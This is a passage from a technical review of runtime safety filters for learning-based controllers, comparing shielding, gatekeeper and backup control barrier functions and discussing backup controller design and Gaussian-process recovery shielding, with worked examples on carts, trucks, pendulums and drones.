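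The learner can regain control before the cart comes to rest. If the learner keeps commanding acceleration, the shield brakes for 1.1 seconds, until the speed falls to 1.45 m/s. The shield then allows one step of acceleration, because the cart is still predicted to stop at 9.995 metres, and brakes again afterwards.

Shielding applies the Simplex decision rule, using a simulation at each step to test whether the next state is recoverable. Bastani proves by induction that the system stays recoverable. The next state is recoverable either because the nominal command passed the test or because the backup is running and the state lies on its path to the invariant set.

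The shield checks only the path from the current state, so its work at each step grows in proportion to N. Verifying a policy in advance requires checking every state and every arrangement of obstacles the robot might meet, and that work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The pole had to stay within 0.15 radians of upright. A neural network learned the task on runs of 200 steps, and it was safe without a shield in runs of that length. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the measured safety of the unshielded network fell to essentially zero, while the shielded one stayed safe. In the shorter runs, the cart covered less distance with the shield than without it. With N set to zero, the shield confined the cart to states near balance, and the cart hardly moved.

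### When the backup vetoes a safe plan

Shielding can reject a nominal command that would have been safe. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s in a clear lane, and its backup is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. A slower car is driving at 6 m/s in the lane between. Starting the lane change would be dangerous from when the first car is 10 metres behind the slower one until it is 6 metres ahead, which takes four seconds at a relative speed of 4 m/s.

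When the first car comes within 10 metres, the shield's test fails because the lane change would no longer be safe after one more step. The shield therefore makes the car change lanes immediately, although nothing is in its way and it could have driven past.

Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". A backup-based filter tests whether the backup could take over, rather than directly testing whether the nominal controller can carry on safely. With shielding, the takeover must be possible after exactly one step. The barrier method has the same weakness because its constraints come from the path the backup would follow if it started now.

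### The latest valid switching time

The remedy of Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, is to vary the switching time. For each candidate time T, the algorithm predicts a path that follows the nominal controller for T seconds and the backup after that. The path is valid if it stays within the limits and reaches the invariant set. In practice, the algorithm tries a grid of times up to a search horizon T_H and selects

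T* = max{T ∈ {0, Δt, 2Δt, …, T_H} : the path with switching time T is valid},

where Δt is the time between control updates. If T* is positive, the nominal controller keeps control.

In the lane example, the car drives on with a horizon of six seconds, because switching after one, two or three seconds would cause a collision but switching after five or six would not. With a horizon of three seconds, the algorithm would find no valid switching time, so the car would change lanes, as it does under shielding.

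The longer search has a drawback that the percentages in a comparison do not show. Under shielding, the backup works from every state the car visits, whereas under gatekeeper the car may pass through states where the backup works only later. The car cannot change lanes during the four seconds it is beside the slower car. If a pedestrian steps into its lane during that time, the certificate for a later switch does not help.

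The gatekeeper search also needs a predictable nominal controller. It simulates that controller for several seconds, so it must have the policy itself or a planned trajectory. Shielding and the barrier method need only the command for the current step, which could come from a pilot or from a policy that explores at random.

A policy that learns while it runs may change during those seconds. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a version that can handle this. After verifying a path, the algorithm commits to it and replaces it only with another valid path. If a later search fails, the machine continues along the committed path, including any remaining nominal part.

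In the simplified version that Kim and colleagues compare, a failed search starts the backup immediately. The two versions agree as long as the model is exact and the nominal policy is fixed, because the rest of the old path is then still a valid candidate. But they can differ if a learning update changes the policy while the car is beside the slower car and the new policy gives no valid path. Starting the backup at that point would cause a collision, while the stored path would still be safe.

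Agrawal and Panagou also bound how far the filter can push the machine from its plan unnecessarily. Let L be a running cost that is zero on the nominal trajectory and positive elsewhere. Since the candidate path follows the nominal one until the switch at t_s, its cost over a planning window that ends at t_H is

B = ∫ L dt, taken from t_s to t_H.

No safe path has a cost below zero, so the chosen path's cost exceeds that of the best path by at most B. If L is 1 whenever the car is off its plan, a switch four seconds into a six-second window gives B = 2. The algorithm can compute B while the machine is running. Unlike the regret bounds for linear systems, B measures departure from the nominal plan, not the quality of that plan.

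The 2022 algorithm also allows for bounded disturbances and obstacles that the robot detects only as it moves. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on a real quadrotor. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) extends the algorithm to uncertain predictions by simulating several random paths for each switching time.

### Adjusting the command with a quadratic program

The backup control barrier function of Chen and colleagues uses the same predictions to limit the command. Let c(τ) be the predicted clearance from the limit τ seconds from now if the backup started immediately. At each update, the filter solves

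minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u ∈ U,

subject to dc(τ)/dt + αc(τ) ≥ 0 for every τ up to the backup horizon,

and a similar condition requires the path to end in the invariant set. Here u_nom is the nominal command, and dc(τ)/dt is the rate at which the actual command u changes the clearance at that point of the predicted path. The positive constant α determines how quickly the clearance may shrink. This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, and standard software can solve it quickly.

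Chen and colleagues prove that the program has a solution at every recoverable state. If the machine follows the backup, it moves along the path the filter predicted, so the predicted clearances do not change and every dc(τ)/dt is zero. The clearances are also non-negative, so the backup's command satisfies all these constraints. The condition at the end of the path holds by a separate assumption, that the backup keeps the invariant set invariant with a suitable α. The backup therefore guarantees that a safe command exists, and the program can select another that is closer to the learner's command.

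The prediction also makes position limits depend on the input. A motor torque does not immediately affect a joint's angle, which is why the angles dropped out of the robot-arm controller with the fixed multiplier. But the torque affects the angle half a second later, so it appears in dc(τ)/dt. Chen and colleagues prove that the input appears in this derivative at almost every state under a mild condition on controllability, so engineers do not need to construct a high-order barrier function.

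For the cart, the tightest condition is the one at the predicted stopping point. With h = 10 − s − v², it becomes

u ≤ −0.5 + αh/(2v).

The table shows the acceleration in m/s² that each filter sends to a cart moving at 2 m/s when the learner outputs +0.5. The shield uses steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Position | Shielding | Barrier, α = 1 | Barrier, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
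| 4 m | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 5.5 m | +0.5 | −0.375 | +0.5 |
| 5.7 m | −0.5 | −0.425 | +0.25 |
| 6 m | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With α = 1, the filter begins to intervene at 2 metres and increases the braking smoothly. The allowed clearance shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the cart never has to brake fully. With α = 10, the filter intervenes about as late as the shield.

A large α also makes the filter sensitive to slow updates, as a steep barrier did for the robot-arm controller. If the cart holds the +0.25 at 5.7 metres for 0.1 seconds, the predicted stopping point moves to 10.002 metres, just past the mark. Shielding avoids this problem because its test covers the whole step.

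### Filter-inactive sets

Kim and colleagues compare the rules independently of any particular task by using the filter-inactive set, the set of states at which a filter leaves the nominal command unchanged. If two filters are both safe, the one with the larger set interferes less often.

Valid(x, T) means that the path from state x under T seconds of nominal control followed by the backup is valid. The inactive set of shielding is the set of states where Valid(x, Δt) is true. The inactive set of gatekeeper is the set of states where Valid(x, T) is true for at least one T with 0 < T ≤ T_H.

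The gatekeeper set contains the shielding set if Δt is no longer than T_H. When shielding accepts the nominal command at a state x, Valid(x, Δt) is true. The gatekeeper search includes T = Δt, so it finds at least this valid time and accepts the command too. Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper in which the search contains a single switching time.

The two sets can also be equal, as they are for the cart. Its backup is full braking, which recovers every state in the viability kernel if the horizon is long enough. If a later switch to the backup is valid, the cart must still be in the kernel after the first 0.1 seconds, so braking then would also work. The same argument applies to any backup that recovers the whole kernel, so a longer search helps only when the backup cannot do this, as in the lane change.

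Kim and colleagues prove a weaker relation for the barrier method. Suppose the barrier filter leaves the nominal command unchanged at a state and at all nearby recoverable states. The nominal controller can then run briefly without interference, and the barrier guarantee keeps the machine recoverable during that time. The backup could take over at the end, so a valid switching time exists. This argument can fail at the edge of the barrier method's inactive set, where the filter may intervene immediately after the current state, so Kim and colleagues do not claim that gatekeeper's set contains all of the barrier method's.

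This result also assumes that the search covers every positive switching time, however short, but a search on a grid can miss some. With α = 20, the barrier filter would let the cart accelerate at 5.7 metres and at all nearby states. The valid switching times there are at most about 0.07 seconds, so a gatekeeper that searches in steps of 0.1 seconds rejects the command.

Both relations compare the filters at a single state. But two filters soon steer a machine into different states, so a larger inactive set alone does not guarantee that the nominal controller will control the machine for more of a run, or that the machine will finish its task. Kim and colleagues tested this in simulation.

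### A disc, a hallway and a highway

In the simplest of the three studies, a robot moves in a plane at 2 m/s, with accelerations of up to 0.5 m/s² in each direction, and must avoid a disc. The nominal controller follows a line on one side of the disc, and the backup drives to a parallel line on the other side. A robot about to pass the disc may be unable to cross safely to the backup line until it has passed. The gatekeeper search accepts many such states, and its inactive set is visibly larger than the other two filters'.

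The hallway study tests whether the difference affects a task. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to travel along a corridor to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through at 3 m/s and starts again from the left each time it reaches the far end. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. The nominal controller drives along the centre line to the goal, and the backup drives to the pocket and waits.

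In the highway task, a car must follow its lane at 10 m/s along 300 metres of straight, five-lane road. The simulation uses an eight-state model that includes tyre forces. In the case Kim and colleagues illustrate, the car's own lane is clear, another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup is a change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

| Filter | Hallway: nominal command kept | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: computation | Highway: nominal command kept | Highway: computation |
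|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, shielding and the barrier method sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then drove to the goal. The goal region is part of the invariant set, so a path that ends there is valid even if the robot cannot return to the pocket from partway along it. The ten-second search horizon was long enough to find such a path. In a much longer corridor, a robot with the same horizon might have kept retreating too.

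On the highway, all three cars reached the goal. Shielding and the barrier method made lane changes that the clear road did not require.

In these percentages, a slight change to a command counts as much as a full override, and the barrier method often makes slight changes. Its percentage also depends on α, as the cart shows. In the hallway, each retreat to the pocket adds backup time, so for a filter that keeps sending the robot back there, the percentage and the failure to reach the goal are not independent results.

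Kim and colleagues averaged each figure over only five trials with random starting conditions. Even five successes in five trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The tasks also suit gatekeeper, because in both the backup is a poor indicator of whether the nominal plan is safe. Dimitra Panagou co-wrote the comparison and both gatekeeper papers. The code is public, so other researchers can test the filters on their own tasks.

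A more important limitation for learning systems is that engineers designed all the nominal controllers by hand. A controller that follows the centre of a lane behaves predictably for the next six seconds, but a neural network in its first hour of training may not, and its plans may often be unsafe at every switching time. The simulations show how much a late switch can help when the nominal plan is sensible, but not how often plans will be sensible during learning.

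A better backup might also have narrowed the gap. If the hallway backup had headed for the pocket or the goal, whichever the robot could safely reach, shielding could have let the robot through too. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues made the backup steer more aggressively and changed its target speed to zero. The recoverable set then almost matched the largest control invariant set that a numerical solver could find. Engineers can therefore improve the backup or use a longer search at run time.

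### Computing in time

The filters had to finish their calculations before the next command was due, which was every 100 milliseconds in the hallway and every 50 on the highway. All the average times in the table are below these limits, although the barrier method used more than half of the available time on the highway. A real-time system also has to meet the deadline in its slowest step, and the averages don't show how long that step took.

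The original gatekeeper search tries the longest switching time first and stops at the first valid one. On the highway the longest time was always valid, so the search rarely needed more than one prediction. In the hallway many candidate times failed, and the search took about eight times as long as shielding. The predictions are independent, so Kim and colleagues ran them in parallel, which cut the search time to that of shielding.

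Most of the barrier method's computing time goes into solving the quadratic program, which has a constraint for every sampled point on the backup's path. With a three-state car model, Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 milliseconds for the prediction and 3.6 milliseconds for the quadratic program. With a 16-state quadrotor, the times rose to 4.9 and 28.3 milliseconds. Computing an invariant set in advance on a grid took 37 seconds for the car and was not feasible for the quadrotor.

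Planning a complete safe trajectory at run time is much slower. Agrawal and Panagou simulated three aircraft that had to fly in formation past 24 danger zones. The total computation took 3.6 seconds with gatekeeper and 303 seconds with a general trajectory optimiser. Aircraft using the optimiser also entered the zones because it did not always find a safe solution. An ordinary barrier filter took 9.5 seconds and also had violations, but its barrier functions were not based on a verified invariant set, so this result is not evidence against the backup version. The gatekeeper aircraft could fall back on the leader's path, which had taken about 13 seconds to compute beforehand. The simulation ignored collisions between aircraft.

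If a calculation runs late, each filter has a safe default. Bastani treats a time-out as a failed test, so the backup runs from a state that the shield has already found recoverable. With gatekeeper, the machine can stay on its committed path. A barrier filter can send the backup's command, which satisfies the constraints even if the solver hasn't finished.

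## Building the backup controller: a braking vehicle and a pendulum

Engineers have to build the backup controller and its invariant set before shielding, gatekeeper or the barrier filter can run. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin consider this work hard.

In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar give three conditions that a backup set and a backup controller must meet together:

- The backup set lies inside the constraint set.
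- The backup's command respects the input limits at every state.
- A system that starts in the backup set stays there under the backup.

The cart with the 10-metre limit meets these conditions easily, because a stationary cart with its brakes on stays where it is. For more complex machines, most earlier designers relied on physical intuition about the particular problem, and Gacsi and colleagues point out that those designers did not always check the third condition.

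### A recipe for a valid pair

Gacsi and colleagues propose a general method and show it first on a system with one state variable,

dx/dt = x³ + u,

where x must stay between −1 and 1 and the actuator can deliver inputs from −0.5 to 0.75. With no input, x moves away from zero faster and faster. The backup cancels the cubic term and adds a pull towards zero:

u = −x³ − 0.5x.

This leaves dx/dt = −0.5x, so x² falls at the rate x², and a system that starts in an interval centred on zero stays there. The argument holds only while the actuator can deliver the commanded input, which reaches its lower limit of −0.5 at x = 0.59 and its upper limit of 0.75 at x = −0.73. The no-saturation region lies between these points, and beyond them the backup applies the largest input available. Gacsi and colleagues choose x² ≤ 0.05 as the backup set, an interval of about ±0.22 that is well inside the no-saturation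 region.

With several state variables and as many inputs, the law becomes

u = g(x)⁻¹[−f(x) + A(x − x*)],

where x* is a rest point and the designers choose the matrix A so that all deviations from x* die out. They then pick any positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. Under the linear system that the law creates, the function

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*)

falls everywhere except at x*. The backup set is the region V ≤ c, with c small enough for the region to fit inside both the constraint set and the no-saturation region. To leave it, the system would have to raise V above c, which cannot happen while the law is unsaturated. Saturation outside the set does no harm to the proof, because the proof makes no claim about those states.

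The method needs a rest point inside the constraint set where the actuators can hold the system without using their full effort. It also needs one controlled variable for each input. An upright pendulum has two state variables and one motor, so the designers apply the linear law to the angle and let the speed follow from it. If they applied it to the speed instead, the resulting set would put no limit on the angle, so it could not fit inside the constraint set.

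### How a weak backup restricts the learner

A backup set of ±0.22 would leave a learner little room, so the filter uses the larger recoverable set. The next table gives the upper end of the recoverable set for the one-variable system, first with the published gain of 0.5 and then with a weaker gain of 0.1, keeping the backup set the same.

| Prediction horizon | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
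| none | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 1 s | 0.369 | 0.247 |
| 2 s | 0.608 | 0.273 |
| 4 s | 0.788 | 0.334 |

No controller can hold the state beyond 0.794, where the cubic term equals the strongest inward input. With the published gain and a four-second horizon, the learner can use nearly all of the viability kernel. With the weaker gain, it loses more than half of the range above zero, although the actuator is just as strong. The lost states are viable, but the backup controller brings the system back from them too slowly for the filter to include them.

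A very strong pull limits the width of the backup set. With a gain of 5, the law saturates at 0.10, so the set can be only about half as wide as the published one. The same law has to keep the system in the set without saturating and also bring it back quickly, and these aims require different gains.

### A truck with one side on ice

Gacsi and colleagues developed the method for a truck that brakes with its right wheels on a slippery surface and its left wheels on one with more grip. Their simulated truck has a mass of 8,850 kg and enters this stretch at 25 m/s. The available friction allows 18 kN of braking force on the left and 6 kN on the right.

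Full braking would stop the truck in about 115 metres, but the stronger force on the left would also turn it. If the tyres offered no resistance, the truck would exceed its permitted turning rate in less than 0.2 seconds. Braking with 6 kN on both sides removes the turning effect but doubles the stopping distance to about 230 metres. Gacsi and colleagues look for a compromise that lets the truck turn slightly without spinning out.

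Their model has three state variables: the forward speed v, the yaw rate ω at which the truck turns, and the slip angle β between the direction it points and the direction it travels. The inputs are the four braking forces. The constraint set is

(β/0.04)² + (ω/0.08)² ≤ 1,

with β in radians and ω in radians per second, so the truck may slip by at most 2.3 degrees. The nominal controller, which involves no learning, applies full force at every wheel.

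The backup sets the front braking forces so that the yaw rate decays as dω/dt = −ω and the truck slows at a modest constant rate. Each rear wheel receives half the force of the front wheel on its side. When the driver steers straight ahead, the published settings give a deceleration of only 0.24 m/s², so the truck would need more than a kilometre to stop on the backup alone. The filter can still brake much harder because it uses the backup to make predictions and does not have to apply the backup's braking forces.

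The backup controller has to brake lightly so that it can correct a turn by releasing the brakes on one side. If it coasted, every braking force would already be at its lower limit of zero, since brakes can slow a wheel but cannot drive it. With the steering straight and no yaw, the control law saturates when the slip angle reaches 0.016 radians.

The backup set is

(β − β*)² + 0.5ω² ≤ 0.00005,

where β* is the slip angle at which the truck settles for the current steering angle. The set extends 0.007 radians in slip angle and 0.01 rad/s in yaw rate from its centre, and covers about 2 per cent of the permitted region.

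The general proof does not apply to this set because the law controls speed and yaw rate, while the set limits slip angle and yaw rate. The law does not control slip angle because the brakes have no direct effect on it on a straight course. Gacsi and colleagues instead plot the set at several moments of the simulation. In each plot, the set lies inside the constraint set, the no-saturation region and the region where the backup satisfies the barrier condition. These plots support invariance in that run, but other roads and drivers would need separate checks.

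A linear approximation of the truck at 25 m/s gives some further support. With the steering held still, the left-hand side of the inequality falls everywhere in the set except at its centre. But the centre moves when the driver steers, and if the front wheels turn faster than about 1.5 degrees per second, the set can move away faster than the truck follows. Gacsi and colleagues state more generally that the driver's steering angle must change slowly, but a driver who has just felt the truck pull to one side may steer quickly.

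In the simulation, the filter with the backup controller kept the truck within its limits. Full braking stopped the truck soonest but exceeded those limits by a wide margin. An ordinary barrier filter, which ignored the limits on braking force and then clipped its commands to fit them, also exceeded the truck's limits and took the longest distance to stop. The filter with the backup controller intervened earlier, and the driver had to steer less.

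The design still excludes much of the permitted region. The filter predicts only 0.1 seconds ahead because its assumption of constant steering soon becomes inaccurate. In that time, the backup reduces the yaw rate by about 10 per cent, so the recoverable set ends near 0.011 rad/s, about a seventh of the permitted 0.08 rad/s. A truck turning faster than this is outside the set, even though it may still be controllable.

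### One controller to return, another to hold

The conflict between holding the set and returning to it disappears if two controllers share the work, as van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, propose. A verified backup holds the set, and an expanding controller, which needs no such verification, brings the system back to it. The combined command is

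u = (1 − η)u_expand + ηu_backup,

where η equals 1 throughout the backup set and falls smoothly to 0 just outside it.

Once the system is in the backup set, only the verified backup acts, so the set remains invariant. Outside the set, the filter tests recoverability as before, but simulates the combined controller instead of the backup alone. If the expanding controller never brings the system into the set from outside, the learner is confined to the set but stays safe.

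Van Wijk and colleagues illustrate this on a double integrator, a system whose input is its acceleration. The position must stay within limits and the input between −1 and 1. Their backup is

u = −2x − 1.6v,

where x is the position and v the speed. At the edge of the backup set it uses up to 99 per cent of the available input, so the gains have almost no room to grow. The set reaches about 0.35 on either side of the origin. If designers multiplied both gains by 30 and repeated the construction, the law would saturate so early that the set would reach only 0.002.

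The law with 30 times the gain does, however, work well as an expanding controller. Suppose the system is at rest at x = 1.6 and the position limits lie farther out. After the two seconds of prediction, the original backup has brought it to 0.16 at a speed of 0.68, which is too fast for the backup set. The stronger law brings it to about 0.30 at a speed of 0.38, which is inside the set. Van Wijk and colleagues also try a smoothed version of the controller that reaches the origin in the shortest time. In their plots, both expanding controllers give a larger recoverable set than the backup alone.

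In a second simulation, a drone tries to land in a narrow space, and its backup is to hover at a fixed point. The standard filter kept the drone safe but too far from the landing point, because the drone always had to be able to return to the hover. A separate expanding controller brought it closer, but it reached the goal only when the filter also adjusted that controller's gains in flight. Changing the gains can invalidate a prediction, so the method treats them as extra state variables, and the quadratic program limits both the thrust and how the gains change.

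Engineers can also enlarge the backup set itself. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches offline for a larger set and a controller that steers the system from it into the original set. The method proves the necessary inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative, so the equations of motion must be polynomials or have polynomial approximations. The search must also start from a valid backup set and controller.

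*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) instead keeps the backup controller and enlarges the set while the machine runs. The algorithm forms chains of small balls in the state space along the backup's predicted paths. It stores a chain after checking that the backup takes every state in one ball into the next and finally into the original set. A later prediction can end in any stored ball, even if reaching the original set from there takes longer than the horizon. In simulation, a drone completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method needed.

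### A neural network as an extra backup

The expanding controller can also be a neural network that learns while the machine runs. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, test this on a simulated inverted pendulum with

d²φ/dt² = sin φ + u,

where φ is the angle from upright and the motor torque u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The largest torque from gravity is 1, so the motor can hold the pendulum still at any angle. The angle must stay within about 2.64 radians of upright and the speed within about 2 rad/s.

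One hand-designed backup holds the pendulum upright and another holds it horizontal, each with its own small backup set. The learner earns the highest reward by holding the pendulum still at 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. The motor is strong enough to do this, but neither backup can recover from that state within the prediction horizon, so a filter with only these two backups keeps the learner away from its target.

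Rabiee and Safari add a network as a third backup. Inside the two backup sets, the hand-designed laws completely replace the network's output, and just outside them, the command changes gradually between the network's output and the hand-designed law. The network therefore only has to learn how to reach one of the sets. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition behind this arrangement, which is that the backup policy can do anything outside a certified base set as long as it agrees with the certified controller inside.

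At each step, the filter simulates all three backups and counts the current state as recoverable if at least one path safely reaches its backup set. An untrained network produces mostly useless paths, so it adds few or no states to the recoverable set. It cannot remove any, because the paths of the hand-designed backups do not depend on it. When the filter has to hand over control, it chooses only among backups whose paths have passed the test with a margin.

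The backup network also learns from the simulated paths. The algorithm gives each path a reward close to its smallest safety margin, including the margin at the end, and stores the path as training data. A path can leave the permitted region in simulation without the pendulum following it. A second network learns the task itself. The pendulum's movements under this second network determine where the simulated paths begin, so the backup network trains mostly near the states that the task requires.

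At the start of training, the target at 0.8 radians lay outside the region recoverable by any of the three backups. After 100 episodes, the network's region had grown to include it. Rabiee and Safari show the growth in plots and give no areas. They compared three versions of the task learner:

| Filter during training | Violations of the limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | several | no safety constraint |
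| Two hand-designed backups | none | lower |
| Two hand-designed backups and the network | none | higher |

The two filtered learners have equal safety records, as the theory predicts. The hand-designed backups already guarantee safety, so the network improves only the reward.

Updating the network could break the guarantee. At 0.8 radians, only the network can recover the pendulum, so an update that made the network worse could leave no valid path from there. In the experiment, updates happen between episodes, and each episode starts from a newly drawn state. A real machine may have nobody to reset it, so its engineers would have to keep using the old network for recovery until the machine returned to a region that the hand-designed backups cover, or until the new network passed the test at the current state.

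The formula for one of the hand-designed backups also needs checking, because as printed it gives zero torque when the pendulum is horizontal and still, but holding the pendulum there takes a torque of 1. The formula probably lacks a constant term. Without that term, the horizontal position is not a rest point, and the method requires both backup sets to be invariant.

### What the designers need to know

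Rabiee and Safari use a learning algorithm that needs no model, but the filter around it uses the pendulum's exact equations. Their theorem includes a margin for what happens between sampled points of a predicted path, but not for errors in the equations. If the real motor were weaker than the model, a path could pass the filter's test in simulation and still fail on the machine. The expanding controllers of van Wijk and colleagues depend on the model in the same way. Engineers can choose such a controller by guesswork because the filter tests it, but the test is unreliable if the model predicts the path inaccurately.

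The truck's designers need the most information. They have to know the mass, the tyre stiffness and the friction available at each wheel, on a surface the truck has only just reached. The model also assumes that braking does not reduce a tyre's sideways grip. A real tyre braking at its friction limit has little sideways grip left, and the nominal controller brakes all four wheels at that limit.

The design effort varies just as much. For the double integrator, the designers solve one matrix equation and check one inequality. The pendulum takes two such designs and a network that must be trained but needs no separate proof. For the truck, Gacsi and colleagues had to choose outputs, derive a moving centre for the set, tune four of its parameters together and check the result by plotting. Their recipe shortens this work, but its main theorem does not cover the case they built it for.

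A backup controller would have been much easier to build for Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin's own example. Their simulation has no gravity, so the arm stays still once it has stopped. A torque that opposes the motion of each joint always removes kinetic energy, whatever the masses of the links. To use this as a backup, engineers would need bounds on the masses and motor torques to predict how far each joint travels before it stops, but they would not need the arm's full equations of motion. The complaint is therefore hard to defend for this arm, though it has more force for a machine that engineers cannot yet model and that does not come to rest by itself.

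Stopping is a safe backup for the arm and the cart, but it fails for several of the other machines. The truck has to keep its brakes partly released on the side with more grip, because braking as hard as possible would spin it. An upright pendulum and an airborne drone both fall when their motors switch off, so their backups must actively hold a position for as long as the danger lasts.

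## Switching to recovery when the model is learned from data

The backup filters described so far predict the backup's path with known equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead uses a statistical model that learns the machine's behaviour from data and estimates how wrong each prediction may be. It applies the usual test to this model, predicting one step of the learner's command followed by the backup.

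### Predictions with error bands

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. For each input, it gives a normal distribution whose mean is the best estimate and whose standard deviation sets the width of an error band. The method assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs, and a distance called the length-scale determines how quickly this similarity fades as inputs move apart.

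Suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any data arrive, and one exact measurement gives the value y. At a distance of r length-scales from that measurement, the estimate is y·exp(−r²/2) and its standard deviation is

√(1 − exp(−r²)).

This is 0 at the measurement, 0.47 half a length-scale away, 0.80 one length-scale away and 0.99 two length-scales away. The band is therefore narrow where the machine has collected data and wide elsewhere.

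Goodall fits one Gaussian process to each state variable to predict how much the variable will change in one step, given the current state and command. The disturbances may have any distribution within a known bounded set, but the sensor errors must be normally distributed with known variances.

### How uncertainty spreads during a recovery

The first prediction starts from a state that the sensors have just measured, but every later one starts from a state that is itself uncertain. Goodall handles this by moment matching, which calculates the mean and variance of the next state and then treats its distribution as normal. For one variable, the rule is

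new variance = old variance + variance of the change + 2 × covariance of the state and the change.

The covariance is negative when the backup pulls different states towards the same point, so a good backup limits the spread. For example, suppose that under the backup

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t),

where the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 0.1 and never exceeds 0.2 in size. Each step multiplies the variance by 0.64 and adds 0.01. Let the safe limits be ±2. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant under the backup, because 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

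If the designers accept a failure probability of 0.0001, the edge of the band lies 3.72 standard deviations from the mean. In the test shown in the table, the learner's command should bring the state to 1.5, and the backup then acts for seven steps.

| Predicted step | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper edge of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learner's command) | 1.50 | 0.100 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.143 | 1.49 |
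| 5 | 0.61 | 0.157 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.164 | 0.93 |

Every band lies within the safe limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, so the state counts as recoverable and the learner keeps control. If the command brought the state to 1.7, the first band would reach 2.07 and the backup would act instead. The test would also fail with a horizon of five steps, because the band would still extend to 1.20.

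With several state variables, the band becomes an ellipsoid. The algorithm checks that each ellipsoid stays within the limits and clear of obstacles. The formulas require a simple backup controller, such as a linear one, but do not restrict the learned policy.

### What the guarantee promises

A policy is ε-safe if, from every permitted starting state,

P(x(t) is safe at every step t) ≥ 1 − ε.

Goodall proves this for a run of T steps. The test at step t accepts a probability εₜ that the recovery will fail, and ε is the sum of these tolerances over the run.

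A small failure probability per step can become large over a long run. If each step failed independently with a probability of 0.001, a run of 1,000 steps would fail with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Goodall adds the per-step probabilities, which gives a valid upper bound whether or not the failures are independent. In this example the sum is 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Designers therefore choose the total first and divide it by the number of steps. A total of 0.1 over 1,000 steps allows 0.0001 per step.

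The experiments appear to use this value. Goodall lists guaranteed safety probabilities of 98 per cent for a 200-step pole-balancing task and 90 per cent for tasks of 1,000 steps. These figures match a tolerance of 0.0001, although the caption beside them gives 0.00001. Each guarantee covers a single episode, so a training run of 500 episodes, each allowed a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, could include ten unsafe episodes on average without contradicting the theorem.

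For a run of unlimited length, Goodall suggests reducing the tolerance over time, for instance to ε/((t+1)²π²). With ε = 0.02, the tolerance for a single test after a million steps is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the errors are exactly normal, the band needs to be only about twice as wide as for a tolerance of 0.0001. But no realistic amount of data could confirm that the errors are normal that far into the tail.

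The theorem also needs the following conditions:

- The dynamics and the backup are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state or command cannot cause a disproportionately large change in the result.
- The system starts inside an invariant set that lies within the safe limits.
- The backup keeps the system in that set under every allowed disturbance and sensor error.
- With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model's errors stay within a certain multiple of its predicted spread.
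- The predicted states are close enough to normally distributed that the designers can ignore skew and heavy tails.

The probability δ must be added to ε, so a run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. The guaranteed probabilities that Goodall lists omit δ. This term also represents a different kind of failure from ε, because a badly calibrated model can make many tests wrong at once.

### Where the bands may be too narrow

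Goodall's equations suggest that the probability of failure could be higher than stated. Each ellipsoid limits the chance of a violation at one predicted step, but a recovery succeeds only if all its steps are safe. If the limit is 0.0001 for each of 20 predicted steps, the bound for one test is 0.002, and the bound for a 200-step episode rises from 2 to 40 per cent. Designers could correct this by dividing the tolerance by 20, which moves the edge of the band from 3.72 to 4.42 standard deviations.

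Moment matching can also underestimate the effect of an error that repeats. Suppose the cart with the 10-metre limit brakes at about 0.5 m/s², and the model's estimate of this deceleration has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². The error is the same at every step, so after two seconds of braking the predicted speed should have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Goodall's formula adds the model's errors as if they were independent from step to step. With 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, it gives only 0.022 m/s, so the uncertainty band is less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

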